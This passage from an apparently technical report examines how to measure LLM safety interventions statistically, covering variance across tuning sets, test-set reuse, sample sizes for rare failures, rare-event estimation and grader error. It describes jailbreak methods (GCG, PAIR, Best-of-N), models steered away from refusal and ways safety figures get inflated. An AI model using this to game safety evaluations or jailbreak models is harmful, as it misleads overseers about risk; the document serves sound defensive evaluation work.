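| Ten random draws from the pooled data | 0.949 to 0.981 | 0.929 to 0.965 |
| Examples ranked highest by one score | 0.974 | 0.489 |

The score in the last row estimates how likely the model is to have seen an example in training. On Llama 3.1, the top-ranked refusals and the top-ranked helpful answers came from the data sets in very different proportions, so the vector also captured differences between the data sets.

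Redrawing from one pool changed steerability by three or four points, while changing the data set changed it by almost 30. A team that only reshuffles its own prompts will therefore underestimate how much the recipe's results could vary with someone else's. These figures probably also understate the variation in a deployed vector, since steerability counts a success at any strength and a service has to pick one. Neither task measures how well the vector makes a model refuse harmful requests, so the figures are evidence about variation but not about safety.

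Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 everyday instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. Refusals of harmful requests helped more than safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests or ordinary helpful answers. Balancing the examples across harm categories also helped. With 150 examples, the attack success rate on jailbreak prompts was 27.4% ± 3.7 for random draws, 23.4% ± 1.1 for balanced draws and 20.4% ± 3.0 for balanced draws of refusals only. With 1,000 examples, the rate for random draws fell to 7.1% and the interval narrowed to ± 0.9, so the choice of examples and the chance variation between draws both mattered less.

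One of their methods always picks the refusals closest to the centre of each category, so it has a single result for each size and no interval. Its attack success rate rose from 13.1% with 250 examples to 15.2% with 350, then fell to 8.4% with 500. Each figure probably depends partly on luck, which would explain the rise better than the extra 100 examples making the model less safe. With only one selection of examples at each size, the results can't show how much the rate varies by luck.

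### Redrawing the tuning set

The remedy is to repeat the whole procedure several times. Each repeat needs a new tuning set, collected in the same way as the first, a new random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and a new run of any search for examples or settings. The report should then give the median, the spread and the worst run, because an operator deploys a single model, which may perform as badly as the worst run.

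Ten repeats can easily miss the worst results. If one tuning set in ten would give a worse result than any seen so far, ten random draws have a 35% chance (0.9 to the power 10) of including none of them. With 29 draws, that chance falls below 5%. At a minute or two per patch, 29 patches take less than an hour of GPU time, although grading 330 answers from each adds to that.

Changing only the seed is not enough. Merzouk and colleagues ran personality tuning eight times on Qwen3-8B, always with the same 66 statements. The variance of a recipe's results has two parts:

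total variance = variance of the averages for different tuning sets + average variance between seeds on the same set

Running eight seeds on one set of statements lets us estimate how much the failure rate varies between seeds for that set, but not how much it varies between sets. A recipe could give a failure rate near zero in all eight runs with one set and near 15% in all eight with another.

Merzouk and colleagues compared different types of statement. Versions that included positive statements reached attack success rates similar to those of the negative-only version but lost more general ability. At a 5% attack success rate, the negative-only version scored at least 19% higher than any other on a short knowledge test. The choice of statements therefore matters at least for usefulness. A redraw would instead keep the type and change the sentences, and the questionnaire collection they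 used has 3,767 statements to draw from.

Someone who downloads a finished model can test that model directly and doesn't need to know how other runs turned out. The spread in results across runs matters to anyone who plans to apply the recipe to their own model or reapply it after each update.

### What else shaped the intervention

A full inventory of the data behind an intervention covers the tuning set and everything else that influenced a choice, including versions the team tried and dropped.

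| Intervention | Tuning set | Other data and choices |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot patch | 1 refusal | 256 candidate refusals; harmful questions and customer data for scoring them; the original model's answers; learning rate and number of epochs |
| Personality tuning | 66 statements | Choice of three traits and of negative statements; stopping point, layers and size of disturbance; HarmBench and general-ability scores for comparing versions |
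| Refusal vector | 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts | 64 validation prompts; layer, token position and strength |

None of this is improper, but the search that found the one-shot patch's single example used several hundred others.

The use of HarmBench in personality tuning is a bigger concern. Merzouk and colleagues compared types of statement by their attack success rate on HarmBench's direct requests, which also provide one of the paper's main results. They say they hadn't expected negative statements to do best, which suggests that they chose the main version after seeing that comparison. The near-zero rates on Qwen3-8B therefore don't come from a held-out test.

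The Mistral results are less affected by selection, because the settings came from Qwen3-8B. They are also much worse, with 33% of direct requests still succeeding. Selection can't explain the whole gap between the two models, since Mistral was less safe to begin with and had less training.

Some of the choices probably made little difference. The attack success rate hardly improved once the disturbance size exceeded 1, and the team used 6, so picking a lucky value would have helped little. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) explains that the risk from tuning on test data depends on how strongly the settings affect the score.

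The inventory should also cover the base model's training data where they are public. Three of the seven data sets in the steering experiment supplied about 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. A test drawn from those three could contain requests that Tülu 3 had already learned to refuse. Nobody outside Meta can check Llama 3.1 for the same overlap.

### What choosing the best version costs

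If a model was fixed before the test and gives no harmful answers to 330 independent requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3.0/330, or 0.9%. If a team tries 100 versions on those requests and reports one with no failures, the earlier formula for choosing from a list adds ln(100), or 4.6, to the numerator. The bound is then (4.6 + 3.0)/330, or 2.3%.

| Versions tried on the same 330 requests | Upper bound for a version with no failures |
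|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% |

Suppose all 100 versions have a true failure rate of 1.5%. Each has a 0.7% chance of getting through 330 requests without a failure. If their results were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one version got through. The team would then report that version with an upper bound of 0.9%, well below its true failure rate. In practice, similar versions tend to fail on the same requests, which makes it less likely that any version passes by luck, but the 2.3% bound holds whether or not the results are independent.

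A hundred versions is not many, since the 100 candidate vectors in the earlier example, at five strengths each, already give 500 interventions.

The table assumes that the team listed its versions before testing any of them. Usually each result influences what the team tries next, so it could have ended up with any of a much larger number of versions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) handles this by counting the possible sequences of feedback. If a team learns only whether each of 20 versions beat the best so far, it receives 20 bits of information, and the bound for a final version with no failures is 5.1%. If it sees the exact number of failures each time, each test has 331 possible results, or 8.4 bits. Twenty tests then provide up to 167 bits, which raises the bound to 36%.

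### How much harm reuse does in practice

Dwork and colleagues also show how misleading a reused test set can be. They generated a training set and a test set of 10,000 examples each. Each example had 10,000 random numbers and a randomly chosen label, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% accuracy on fresh data. They kept the numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier that predicted the label by a vote of the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the test set but about 50% accurate on fresh data. They had used the test set only to check which correlations held up, much as a researcher might check candidate layers on HarmBench before reporting a HarmBench score.

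Reuse has done far less harm in real research. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that thousands of papers had used. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* recounts that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet images, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the ranking of ImageNet models stayed very consistent. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a data science platform, that found little overfitting when models were tested on fresh data from the same source. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), about 60% of automated searches for good settings showed no sign of overfitting to the validation data.

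This is good evidence that ordinary reuse rarely ruins a benchmark, but it applies only partly to refusal tests, which are much smaller. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* reports little cause for concern when a test set has at least ten thousand items and the models were fixed beforehand. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), the worst-case inflation after i looks at N items grows in proportion to √(i/N). For 20 looks, that factor is 0.02 with ImageNet's 50,000 images and 0.25 with 330 requests.

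*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that tasks with many classes are harder to overfit. By that argument, a refusal test would be easier to overfit than ImageNet, because its grader usually has two classes rather than a thousand.

The most important difference is that smaller effects matter for a safety intervention. An error of one percentage point would hardly affect a ranking of image classifiers, but for a safety intervention it could mean a thousand harmful answers in every 100,000 harmful requests instead of none.

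### Sealing the test set

The simplest protection is to split the harmful requests into a development set and a sealed set before tuning begins. The team can use the development set as often as it likes to choose examples, layers, strengths and stopping points, and to measure the spread between repeated runs. It does not use the sealed set until the intervention is final. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends the same division for science in general, with researchers forming hypotheses on one set of data and using the other only to confirm them before publication.

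If the team has tuned ten models, it also has to choose one for deployment before it opens the sealed set. If that model has no failures on 330 sealed requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.9%. If the team instead tests all ten and then picks one with no failures, the bound is 1.6%.

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets analysts reuse a test set safely. It confirms a result if the training and test scores roughly agree, and otherwise returns a figure with added noise. In their experiment it prevented overfitting, but its reported accuracy could be off by up to four percentage points. On 330 requests, that is an error of up to 13 harmful answers, which is far too large to support a claim that the failure rate is close to zero.

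A written plan keeps other choices from depending on the results. It should record:

- the exact model, intervention, system prompt and sampling settings
- where the test requests come from and how many there are
- the grader, its rules and the treatment of garbled answers
- the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed
- what the team will do if the intervention fails

The team should file a dated copy with someone outside the project, or in a public registry, before it opens the sealed set. Otherwise, if it dislikes the result, it could still change the grader's rules or drop a few inconvenient requests, perhaps with a good reason for each change.

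For an intervention already tuned on a public benchmark, the equivalent is a confirmation sample of new requests that played no part in any choice. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows how much this can change the conclusion. Raj steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, including refusal. For each of the 56 combinations, Raj first chose the layer, then the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the loss on three general-ability tests within a limit. Raj then froze the settings, tested them on new questions, and did not choose new settings after a failure.

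The effect on behaviour was almost the same on the new data, with an average gain of 0.124 compared with 0.125 on the selection data. The settings kept to the limit on lost ability much less reliably. With a limit of one percentage point, steering was worthwhile in 24 combinations, but only nine of those passed both the behaviour and the ability tests on new data. With a limit of three points, 40 out of 55 passed. All of these settings had met the limit on the selection data, so the failures appeared only on the new data.

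This probably happened because the search looked for the strongest steering that still met the limit. Such a search tends to pick settings close to the limit, some of which met it only by luck. Raj also points out that the pass criterion is strict for samples of this size, so some of the failures may not reflect a real loss of ability. A safety team that looks for the weakest intervention with no observed failures could also pick one that passed only by luck.

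Testing on a fresh sample corrects for selection only on the kind of test in that sample. In Raj's main behaviour tests, the models chose between two answers. When they wrote free answers instead, their average refusal score was 2.51 out of 4 with the refusal vector added and 2.62 without steering.

If the intervention fails the sealed test and the team reads the failures to fix them, the sealed set becomes a second development set, and the next version needs new requests. To avoid collecting a new set each time, an outside party can hold the requests and reveal only whether each version passed. Dwork and colleagues prove guarantees for this kind of limited feedback. If the plan allows five attempts and the team stops at the first pass, only five versions could pass. With 330 requests and no failures allowed, the upper bound is (1.6 + 3.0)/330, or 1.4%.

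## How many test requests a low failure rate takes

A sealed test set gives an unbiased count of harmful answers, but a small one can easily miss a failure rate that would matter in use. The number of requests a team needs depends on what it wants to claim about the model, so it should write down the claim before collecting the requests.

### Writing down the claim

For a homework helper, the claim might be: "We are 95% confident that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of the harmful requests that our written procedure generates. It answers each request once, at temperature 0.7, and our chosen grader decides which answers are harmful." Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often.

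The source of the requests is the hardest part to specify. A benchmark's requests aren't drawn at random from a known population, so it isn't clear which other requests the results apply to. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining a source exactly. One program links harmful questions with related meanings into a network, then follows random paths through it to produce conversations of several turns. Each run is an independent draw, so the team can count failures and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact range of failure rates compatible with the count. In one test, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. That figure applies only to prompts the program can generate, and real users may not write such prompts.

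Anyone claiming a low failure rate also has to state whether it is a share of requests or of answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive answers, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 answers could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

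### How low the rate has to be

ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that scale, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, point out, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million still occurs thousands of times a day. Most messages are harmless, though, and the failure rate applies only to the harmful ones:

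harmful answers per day = requests per day × share that are harmful × failure rate

A service that receives a million requests a day, one in a thousand of them harmful, would give ten harmful answers a day at a failure rate of 1%. It would need a failure rate of about 0.0003% to give only one a year. An internal tool that receives ten harmful requests a year would give one harmful answer in ten years at a 1% failure rate.

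How many harmful answers a team should accept depends on what each one costs. Kaur turns this into a threshold for the strength of the evidence. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the failure rate is too high and H₀ the hypothesis that it is acceptable. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

P(H₁ given the result) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(H₀ given the result) × cost of a needless delay

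Dividing one cost by the other gives the loss ratio, L. If a wrong release would cost a hundred times as much as a needless delay, L is 100, and the team should release only if the odds of H₁ after the test are at most 1 to 100. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are the odds before it, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ. This ratio is the probability of the observed result under H₁ divided by its probability under H₀. The condition for release is therefore

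Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1/(L · O₀)

If L is 100 and the prior odds are even (O₀ = 1), τ is 0.01, so the result has to be at least 100 times more likely from an acceptable model than from one that fails too often. A team with little reason to trust a new intervention might start from odds of 4 to 1 against it, which lowers τ to 0.0025.

If a test of n independent requests finds no failures, the likelihood ratio is

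Λ = [(1 − rate under H₁) / (1 − rate under H₀)]ⁿ

Kaur sets the acceptable failure rate at half the rate that is too high. To reach a τ of 0.01, a team needs 915 requests without a failure to favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, 9,204 to favour 0.05% over 0.1%, and 92,097 to favour 0.005% over 0.01%. No failures on AdvBench's 520 requests would give a Λ of 0.77 between 0.05% and 0.1%, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate.

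L and the prior odds are both guesses, but the required number of requests grows only with their logarithm. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases the number from 915 to 1,372, and starting from odds of 4 to 1 against the model, with L still at 100, increases it to 1,190. The choice of acceptable rate can matter just as much. If H₀ were a rate of 0.1% instead of 0.5%, 509 requests would be enough to favour it over 1%, but the test would be of little use for a model whose true rate was between 0.1% and 1%.

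### Tests with no failures, or only a few

A 95% upper bound is simpler because it needs no costs or prior odds. If the failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance that n requests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small rates this is close to 3/n, the limit used above for models fixed before the test. Statisticians call it the rule of three. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is about 3.7/n. Anyone reporting a limit should state which version they used.

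Solving for n gives the size of a zero-failure test, n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The second column of the table lists Kaur's figures for this test. The other columns allow one or two failures and give the n at which a model with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of failing no more than that many times.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
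| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 474,385 | 629,578 |

Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many test requests. Llama 3.1 with the one-shot patch gave no harmful answers to 330 requests, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.9%. That is just enough to claim a rate below 1% on requests like those in HEx-PHI. Claiming a rate below 0.1% would take about nine times as many requests. The same calculation for tests with failures gives upper bounds of about 13% for the patched Qwen (33 harmful answers out of 330) and about 20% for the patched Mistral (54 out of 330).

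Allowing one or two failures makes the test longer but less likely to reject a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the claimed 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing the zero-failure test, since a single harmful answer among 299 is enough. That chance falls to 8% if the test allows one failure in 473 requests, and to 3% if it allows two in 628. A model with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing in all three cases.

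Before testing, the team has to choose how many failures it will allow. Suppose it runs 299 requests, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 473 in the hope of seeing no more. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would then have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%.

### Why comparing two models takes more requests

Papers on cheap interventions usually claim that the new model fails less often than the old one. Showing this for low rates takes far more data than putting a limit on one model's rate, because chance affects both counts and the difference between them can be small. The standard formula for the number of requests per model is

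n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.645 limits the chance of falsely finding an improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from p₁ to p₂. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 3,679 requests per model, which is Kaur's figure, or about 4,670 if the test also has to detect a change for the worse. At 3,679 requests, the two models would give about 37 and 18 harmful answers.

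On AdvBench's 520 requests, the old model would be expected to give about five harmful answers and the new one about three, a difference that chance often produces. In Kaur's simulations, such a test had a power of 22.6%, and one with 400 HarmBench requests had 18.7%. So a benchmark large enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 1% can still be much too small to show that a halving of the rate was not due to chance.

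These figures assume that each model gets its own random sample of requests. In practice, researchers send both models the same list, which can considerably reduce the number of requests needed, though not if the two models' failures are unrelated. Only the requests on which the models differ then count. In the best case, the new model never fails where the old one succeeded, so the models differ on 0.5% of requests, always in the new model's favour. Five such differences would be fairly convincing, because if the models were equally safe, all five would favour the new one only one time in 32. About 1,350 requests give an 80% chance of seeing at least five.

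The original Llama 3.1 gave five harmful answers on HEx-PHI, and the patched version gave none. All five differences favour the patched model. By this reasoning, that is fairly convincing evidence that it is safer than the original on requests of this kind, though the evidence rests on only five answers.

### Requests that succeed or fail together

All the numbers so far assume independent requests. Thirty wordings of a request for malware aren't independent, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse most of the others. The usual correction, which comes from survey research, is

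effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of requests, m is the number in each request family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If ρ is 0, the results are unrelated and every request counts in full. If ρ is 1, all the requests in a family have the same result, so each family counts as one request.

Suppose a test has 330 requests in 11 families of 30, with a ρ of 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, so the 330 requests carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.5% on the failure rate, compared with 0.9% if all 330 requests were independent.

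Adding more requests to the same families soon stops helping. With 11 families and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 110, however many wordings the team writes. Adding new families helps much more. At the same correlation, a team could reach the equivalent of 299 independent requests with 57 families of ten requests each.

The formula is an approximation that describes how correlation widens the spread of an average, and Kaur warns against using the resulting number as a real sample size in an exact interval. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For the same 11 families and the same ρ, the model gives an upper bound of about 2.0%. The formula led to a bound that was too high in this case, but ignoring the families would have given one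 half as large as it should be.

Both methods need a value for ρ, and the team can't estimate one from a test with no failures, because such a test doesn't show whether failures cluster. The team has to use a run that did produce failures, perhaps with an earlier version of the model on the development set. If it has no such run, it should assume a high value.

### Sampling the same request again

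Repeating the same request is an extreme case of testing a family of similar requests. Zhang and colleagues report no failures for the patched Llama 3.1 in 13 tests, which covered different kinds of earlier damage and each used the same 330 requests. If all 4,290 answers were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.07%. But the repetitions mainly show that the patch works after different kinds of damage. They add very little evidence about new requests, for which the bound stays close to 0.9%.

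Repetition is instead useful for finding requests that the model refuses only some of the time. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A grader sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one kind of answer, though some of that variation came from the grader.

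Larsen also found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over all 20 in 92.5% of cases. Using three answers raised agreement to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed, a single answer matched the majority of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

A majority verdict is a lenient standard for safety, because a request that gets 8 harmful answers and 12 refusals counts as refused, yet someone who wants the harmful answer can ask again. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer for 454 of the roughly 3,500 combinations of request and model. For 69% of those 454, the estimated number of attempts needed to get one was five or fewer.

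In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on about 225 requests from a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. With three answers per request at temperature 0, 82% of request-model pairs showed no failures, and most of the models looked similar. With 20 to 100 answers per request, depending on the temperature, models with similar benchmark scores differed in failure rate by up to a factor of two. For most requests, the estimates stabilized only after 20 to 50 answers.

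Tests with few samples per request don't systematically underestimate the average failure rate, although Broadwater concludes that they underestimate the risk. If a model fails on a request 10% of the time, a single answer has a 10% chance of showing the failure, so the errors cancel out over many requests. But such tests can't identify which requests fail occasionally. A team that wants the average rate and can collect 3,000 answers should generally collect one answer to each of 3,000 requests. If it wants to know whether a persistent user could get instructions for a specific serious harm, it should sample the same requests many times.

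In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models the 313 harmful requests of StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. The table compares these samples with a single answer generated by always picking the most probable token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
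|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For some requests, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 samples or more. The right-hand column counts requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so it isn't a failure rate per answer. It also depends heavily on the grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put about 63% of requests in that column even if every answer were harmless. Even so, the ranking of the models could depend on the number of attempts. Qwen overtook Llama 3.1 as the safer of the two after about 1,000 samples per request.

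### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Ordinary testing eventually takes too many requests to be practical. Kaur calculates that a team that can run at most 100,000 independent requests can't get even a factor of two in evidence from a test with no failures once the failure rate in question is below about 0.0014%. Methods from physics and engineering can estimate much smaller probabilities, but the ones researchers have adapted to sampled answers mostly work on one request at a time.

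Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by steering it away from refusal, with the same kind of vector that can serve as a defence when added. The copy gives harmful answers often, so a few hundred samples contain plenty of them. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the real model was to produce it:

estimated probability = (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of [p(answer) / q(answer)]

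Here k is the number of samples, p is the answer's probability under the real model and q is its probability under the unsafe copy. Suppose p is 0.0001 and q is 0.1 for a certain harmful answer. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer should appear about 50 times, each with a weight of p/q = 0.001, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001. Sampling from the real model would take 10,000 answers on average to produce it once.

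In their experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and the copy has to be able to produce every harmful answer that the real model can. The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, because the comparison figures came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request and the team left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer.

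Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the copy's weights instead of steering it, so they don't need examples of the rare behaviour. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. When the event was the presence of particular tokens and its probability was below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were much easier to check than harmfulness. On the smaller model, estimates from 128 samples could still be off by a factor of about 16 for the rarest events.

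The main danger is that the copy finds only some of the ways the real model can fail. If half of the real model's probability of harmful answers lies in answers that the copy almost never gives, most estimates will be about half the true value, and the samples won't show the error. Occasionally the copy will give one of these answers, and its enormous weight will push the estimate far too high. Yang and colleagues monitor the weights during training to reduce this risk, but the weights can be stable even when the copy misses some of the failures.

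Liu and colleagues' method uses only the real model, with no unsafe copy. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by the model's internal activations. It then drops some answers from crowded groups and duplicates others in sparse ones. The duplicates share the original's weight, so an unfinished answer with a weight of 0.01 might become ten with a weight of 0.001 each. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for any grouping, although a poor grouping makes single runs less reliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related splitting technique to the activations themselves.

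None of these estimates is a guaranteed upper limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) provides a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer. The method treats all possible answers to a request as a tree in which each branch is a next token with a known probability. It searches the branches that look most likely to lead to harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability can't be lower than this sum, however much of the tree remains unexplored.

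They applied this to Llama 3.2 3B and a request about an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its interval for the probability of one ran from zero to about 5%. The tree search showed that the probability was at least 6 in ten million at temperature 0.8, but its best lower bound at temperature 0.2 was below one in a billion billion. These bounds rely on a grader that can judge unfinished answers and never has to reverse a verdict of "harmful". In this experiment, the grader looked for certain words. A lower bound can show that a model is too risky to release, but not that it is safe.

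These figures also depend on the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite StrongREJECT requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewrite. Using the estimates for 30% of the rewrites, they predicted fairly accurately how bad the worst of the rest would be. But both groups came from the same rewriting process, so this doesn't show that the method would work for requests from another source.

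A skilled person who keeps changing the request can search for such wordings directly. Kaur's threshold applies here too, but the unit to count is the whole campaign, because an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has made one attempt. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of models that are too risky and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. About 4,400 clean requests would provide the same amount of evidence for a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. Three independent campaigns that all fail would bring Λ below 0.01. But if the same expert could also break 85% of acceptable models, one failed campaign would give a Λ of only 0.67. The team therefore needs to know how often its experts succeed against both kinds of model. For a one-shot patch, it could start by testing them on the damaged model before the patch.

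## Checking the grader that decides what counts as harmful

Every failure count so far has relied on a grader. Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful answers from the patched Llama 3.1 because HarmBench's grader, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, flagged none of the 330. The upper bound of 0.9% therefore applies to flagged answers. A bound on harmful answers also requires knowing how often the grader is wrong.

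### Missed harms and false alarms

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The answers it flags are a mixture of harmful ones that it caught and harmless ones that it got wrong:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

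Rogan and Gladen derived this correction for screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It works only if the grader flags a larger share of harmful answers than of harmless ones.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 5.5% of answers as harmful. The corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.055 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 0.6%, so about nine in ten flags are false alarms. If the specificity were 0.96, the corrected rate would be 1.7%, and if it were 0.94, below zero. When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on the specificity, which nobody knows to the nearest percentage point.

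*Escaping Alignment* (2026) audited a small grader, Granite Guardian, on the 20 requests that were hardest to jailbreak. The grader flagged about 1.4% of the answers as harmful, and almost all of those flags were wrong.

If the grader flags nothing, its only possible errors are missed harms. The probability that it flags an answer is at least the true rate of harmful answers times its sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it catches. A test of 330 requests with no flags limits that product to 0.9%, so the true rate could be as high as 0.9% divided by the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.8, that is about 1.1%.

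*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four graders on 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful. HarmBench's grader missed 12% of the harmful answers and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. WildGuard missed 2% and Llama Guard 3 missed 4%, and both flagged 12% of the harmless answers. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful answers. If the grader catches only 88% of harmful answers, as HarmBench's did, the upper bound on the patched Llama's failure rate rises to 1.03%, which is just too high to claim a rate below 1%.

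### Near chance on the answers that get flagged

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) checked graders used in jailbreak tests against a large set of human ratings. They sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using five methods: plain requests sampled many times, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a grader's score to guide its search, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the spelling. People then rated answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

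The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The larger figure is right, because it is the sum of the 2,370 answers the team labelled and the 4,272 that hired labellers rated. The paper also swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless answers. People judged 1,437 answers harmful, which is 22% of the total, not 78%.

For the main comparison, the team used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each model and attack, 2,746 in total. On average, the four graders (HarmBench's, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge) did little better than a coin flip, which would be right half the time. On plain requests, HarmBench's grader was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Moving the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't help much. JailJudge's score for ranking harmful answers above harmless ones (0.5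 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama's answers.

These errors inflated the reported attack success rates. The team multiplied each rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also judged harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. An attack that makes many attempts gives the grader many chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

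The study provides much less evidence about missed harms. To save effort, people labelled only answers that another grader, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had already flagged. This left out most ordinary refusals, which are easy to grade, and any harmful answers that StrongREJECT had passed. Correcting for precision removes only false alarms, so it can only lower the measured failure rate. Suppose a grader flags 40 of 1,000 answers and people confirm ten. The corrected failure rate is 1%, but if another ten harmful answers are among the 960 that nobody read, the true rate is 2%.

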